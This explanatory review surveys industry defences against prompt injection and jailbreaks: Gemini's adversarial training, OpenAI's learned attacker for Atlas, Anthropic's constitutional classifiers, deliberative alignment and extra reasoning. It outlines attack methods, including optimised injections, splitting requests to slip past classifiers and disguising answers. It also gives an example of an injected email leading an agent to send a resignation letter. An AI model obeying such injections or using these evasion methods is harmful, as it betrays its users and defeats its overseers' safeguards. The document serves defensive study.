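### Google's fine-tuning of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained a commercial model on optimised attacks and then attacked it again. In the threat model, an attacker plants text in a user's email or calendar to make the assistant that reads it send out private information from the conversation, such as a passport number.

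The attacker must write the injection without seeing the conversation. Google therefore optimised each injection on one set of invented conversations and tested it on others. A success rate of 70% means that a single injection worked in 70% of the new conversations.

The team built four automated attackers:

- Actor-critic uses one language model to write injections and another to suggest improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will take the harmful action.
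- Beam search adds random tokens to a plain malicious instruction and keeps those that raise this probability.
- TAP, adapted from the jailbreak method, sees only Gemini's replies. It scores each by how closely it matches the exact command the attacker wants.
- Linear generation shows a language model injections that have already worked and asks for variations suited to new situations.

Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one of the first three attacks succeeded in over 70% of conversations in every setting. A highly successful injection cost less than $10 to produce.

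#### Training on the attacks

To train Gemini 2.5, Google first wrote varied conversations involving many tools and kinds of private data. It then used the first three attackers to find injections that worked, and linear generation to produce thousands more from them.

To get examples of good behaviour, the team added a warning to the prompt telling the model not to reveal private information. It kept the replies in which the attack failed and used another model to remove any that still obeyed the injection. The remaining replies carried out the user's original request. The team trained Gemini on these examples through supervised fine-tuning, alongside reinforcement learning on attacks.

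The injections in the fine-tuning data were optimised, but Shi and colleagues had found and saved them beforehand. The fine-tuning stage therefore resembles cascade adversarial training for images more than PGD training. They do not explain whether the reinforcement learning stage searched for new attacks as the model changed.

#### Results against attacks that adapted

The table shows how often the best injection from each attacker obtained a passport number. The team ran new searches against each model. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

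| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0.0% |

Attack success rates fell by 47 percentage points on average. Beam search accounted for most of that drop, and without it the average was 29 points. The training worked best against strings of random tokens and worst against injections written in ordinary language, which are also harder for a filter to detect.

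The zero result for beam search may partly reflect a failed search. In tests of eight other defences on Gemini 2.0, injections optimised without a defence in place sometimes worked better against that defence than injections optimised with it in place. Shi and colleagues compare this to gradient masking.

TAP took 2,160 queries to find its best calendar injection against the adversarially trained model, half as many as against Gemini 2.0, so extra effort does not explain its 94.6% success rate. A single comparison like this is noisy, but it gives no evidence that training increased the number of queries the attack needs.

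Before running these searches, Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 92% for the older model. The researchers acknowledge that this result alone would have led them to overestimate the new model's robustness. A test that uses optimised attacks is not adaptive if the attacks were optimised against a different model.

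#### A warning in the prompt

In the only available comparison, adding the warning to the prompt protected Gemini more than adversarial training did. With the warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 in the calendar test, even though its search could adapt to the warning.

But a product can't forbid the model from ever revealing private information, since users sometimes want it to send their details to someone. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning suits these simple tests, in which the attacker needs only one extra action, and might fail in more complicated ones.

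They report no noticeable loss of general ability from the training, and cite Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 1,392 on LMArena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between chat replies. This is a useful counterexample to the heavy losses in some academic experiments. However, the training might make an assistant ignore legitimate instructions in a document, a form of over-refusal that people comparing chat replies would not necessarily notice.

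### OpenAI's learned attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training that comes closer to attacking the current model. Atlas is a web browser in which an AI agent can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections against this agent.

Before committing to an injection, the attacking model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model can then revise the draft and test it again, several times if necessary. OpenAI hides the agent's reasoning from the public, so outside attackers learn less from each failure.

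This attacker found injections that made the agent carry out harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

OpenAI continually trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, concentrating on attacks that still succeed. By December 2025 it had released one such version to all Atlas users. The company also uses the attacks to improve its monitoring and the agent's instructions, and adds techniques seen in real attacks to the process.

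Repeatedly attacking and retraining the agent follows the logic of robust optimisation, though on a slower cycle than PGD training. OpenAI gives no success rates from before or after the retraining, so its account shows that the company uses the method but not how well it works. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like online fraud, will probably never be fully solved.

### Anthropic's classifiers

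Anthropic used generated attacks to train classifiers that are separate from the chat model and monitor its inputs and outputs. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a novice would need reliable help with many steps.

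They began with lists of permitted and forbidden topics, which they call a constitution. A language model without safety training wrote questions and answers on both. Other programs then translated or paraphrased them, or disguised them with known jailbreak methods, sometimes combining several changes. In a further stage, they gave a language model descriptions of known methods and asked it for new attacks, including long conversations.

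The system also has an output classifier, which scores the chat model's reply after every token and stops the reply once the score passes a threshold. An attacker therefore has to make the chat model write harmful content and also get that content past the classifier.

#### Human and automated tests

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make it answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody got it to answer all ten with even half the detail of an unprotected model, and nobody got more than six answers with close to the unprotected model's level of detail.

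This was a strong adaptive test, but its criterion for a successful attack was strict. In Scale AI's tests of circuit breakers and similar defences, a red-teamer needed only one harmful reply to succeed on a request. Anthropic's participants did extract some harmful information, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests, so Sharma and colleagues built a second version. They tested it automatically on disguised chemical-weapons requests that they had kept out of training. The model refused over 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without. Refusals of real users' requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, while running costs rose by 23.7%. The low refusal rate was measured on this second version, but the long human test was done on the prototype.

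#### The second generation

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak in the first generation. Further tests exposed two general weaknesses. An attacker could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and have the model reassemble it, or have the model disguise its answer, for instance by replacing the names of chemicals. The input and output classifiers each checked only half of the exchange, so they could miss how the two halves were connected.

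Anthropic replaced them with a classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. This more than halved successful attacks by human testers but increased compute use by 50%. To use less compute, the final system first screens every conversation with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the chat model's activations, and passes only suspicious conversations to the larger classifier.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic and more than 1,700 hours of human testing. No attack obtained detailed answers to all eight test questions. Anthropic reports one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts and estimates that the classifiers add about 1% to the computation required.

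Some attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. The model's score on a test of advanced science questions fell from 74% to as low as 32% under certain disguises. But the loss varied between methods, and Anthropic expects attackers to find disguises that preserve more of the model's ability.

The published description of the first generation does not include a search that repeatedly adjusts attacks against the classifier being trained. Its training data is closer to WildJailbreak, in that a language model recombined known tactics. The classifiers' stronger results may be due as much to covering a narrow subject and checking the model's output as to the training attacks.

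### Teaching the model written rules

All these methods depend on finding attacks to train on. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an approach meant to generalise without a list of attacks. The model learns the text of the company's safety rules and works through the relevant ones before it replies.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. It puts the rules for a type of request into the prompt, has the model reason and answer, and filters the results. It then removes the rules from the saved examples. Fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to recall the rules when they aren't in the prompt. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a reward model with access to the rules scores the answers.

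A written rule can apply to requests that look nothing like the training examples. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user sends a harmful request in a simple cipher. The model decodes it while reasoning, identifies the attempt to trick it, recalls the rule and refuses. This addresses the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described, because the model uses its ability to read the cipher before deciding whether to answer.

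*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* gives another reason to expect better generalisation. In its experiments, sampling more replies to an unfamiliar jailbreak and selecting among them greatly improved safety. The models therefore had much of the knowledge they needed, but ordinary refusal training had taught them to rely on superficial cues and did not bring that knowledge out reliably.

OpenAI reports that o1, its first model trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while also refusing fewer harmless requests. The jailbreak evaluation was static because it used StrongREJECT, a fixed collection. OpenAI's summary does not list the kinds of attack in the training prompts, so it is hard to judge how unfamiliar the test attacks were. Later work still found failures, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces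 unsafe behaviour in such models to the base model.

### More reasoning as a defence

If reasoning about the rules helps, more reasoning might help further. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They did no adversarial training for the tasks. They object that it requires the developer to know in advance which changes an attacker may make, and nobody can list these for language.

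Many of the tests gave the model an arithmetic problem and told it to ignore a marked passage, which the attacker filled with text meant to produce a particular wrong answer. As the model used more computation for reasoning, the attack success rate usually fell towards zero. This happened both when the attacker used a long list of misleading examples and when the attacker was adaptive, a language model that could revise its attempt up to 25 times. Injections on web pages also stopped working in most settings.

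The team also let the attacker optimise embeddings directly. More reasoning helped the model resist these attacks in nearly every task, but the attacker succeeded almost every time when it could optimise enough embeddings without restriction.

#### Harmful requests

The results were much weaker for harmful requests. The adaptive attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to the test than to the model, because the attacker often removed any sign of bad intent and asked for general information. OpenAI's rules might allow that information, but the grader still counted it as harmful.

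That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't answer the main question. Extra reasoning helped most when the rule was clear, and many real harmful requests fall under rules that people find hard to apply.

Better evidence came from 40 human red-teamers, who tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

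| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The largest amount of reasoning roughly doubled the work needed to find an attack, but about one attempt in 23 still succeeded. Redwood's three rounds of adversarial training increased the work needed to attack its injury classifier by a similar factor.

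Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini think less, which made it easier to mislead. However, a developer could watch for unusually short reasoning, and most of the other attacks did not shorten the model's reasoning.

#### Tests on open models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar pattern in 12 open reasoning models. They varied each model's reasoning budget from 100 to 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of injected instructions at the largest budget, up from 35% at the smallest. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every budget. All these tests used fixed datasets, so they do not show how the models would fare against an attacker who searches for inputs that work.

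The benefit of longer reasoning reversed when Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning instead of the final answer. As one 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning grew longer, the share of injection tests in which that reasoning stayed free of malicious content fell from about 90% to below 20%.

Longer reasoning can increase risk because each token is another chance to reveal something harmful, just as each repeated attempt gives an attacker another chance to succeed. If each token had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing something harmful, the chance of at least one such token would be about 1% in 100 tokens and 80% in 16,000. An injected instruction that appears only in the reasoning may do no harm, but a leaked password does if the attacker can read it. Hiding the reasoning helps less when the model can use tools during reasoning, because it may act on an injected instruction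 before it reaches an answer.

### Reasoning combined with adversarial training

Images are a harder test, because attackers can search them efficiently with gradients. Zaremba and colleagues tested an image-reading version of o1 on pictures altered to fool Google's Bard. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that more reasoning lowered the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%. They proposed that a model can follow a safety rule only if it can still make sense of the attacked input, and that adversarial training provides this ability.

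The experiment used three related models that read images. Each picture contained an insulting sentence, and a PGD attack changed the pixels to make the model repeat it. In half the tests, the prompt included an instruction to ignore any text in the picture. The table gives the attack's loss after 300 steps, averaged over two runs. A higher loss means the model was less likely to write the sentence.

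| Model | Adversarial training | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Image encoder only | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Encoder and instruction training | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the model with the most adversarial training. Similarly, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model gained little robustness from thinking longer until the team adversarially trained its image encoder. Longer reasoning then helped substantially.

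In these experiments, reasoning added to the benefit of adversarial training but could not replace it. The result may apply less to attacks in fluent text than to inputs made of garbled tokens, because a model can read fluent text but may fail to interpret garbled tokens at all.

### Missing comparisons

None of the companies' accounts compares two versions of a deployed model that differ only in whether training included generated attacks. Gemini 2.5 was both adversarially trained and more capable than Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues think the greater capability made the measured gain smaller, because models that follow instructions better can also follow injected ones better.

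A success rate for a finished product has the same limitation. Anthropic's figure for prompt injections against Claude Opus 5, for example, measures how well that model resisted a particular attacker. It can't separate the effect of adversarial training from the effects of general ability or other safety training.

Companies have some reason to withhold details. Sharma and colleagues left out parts of their method to protect the system, and a full list of training attacks would help an attacker see what the training missed. But a company could run the same adaptive search before and after retraining, then publish the success rates and the change in refusals of harmless requests without revealing any attacks.
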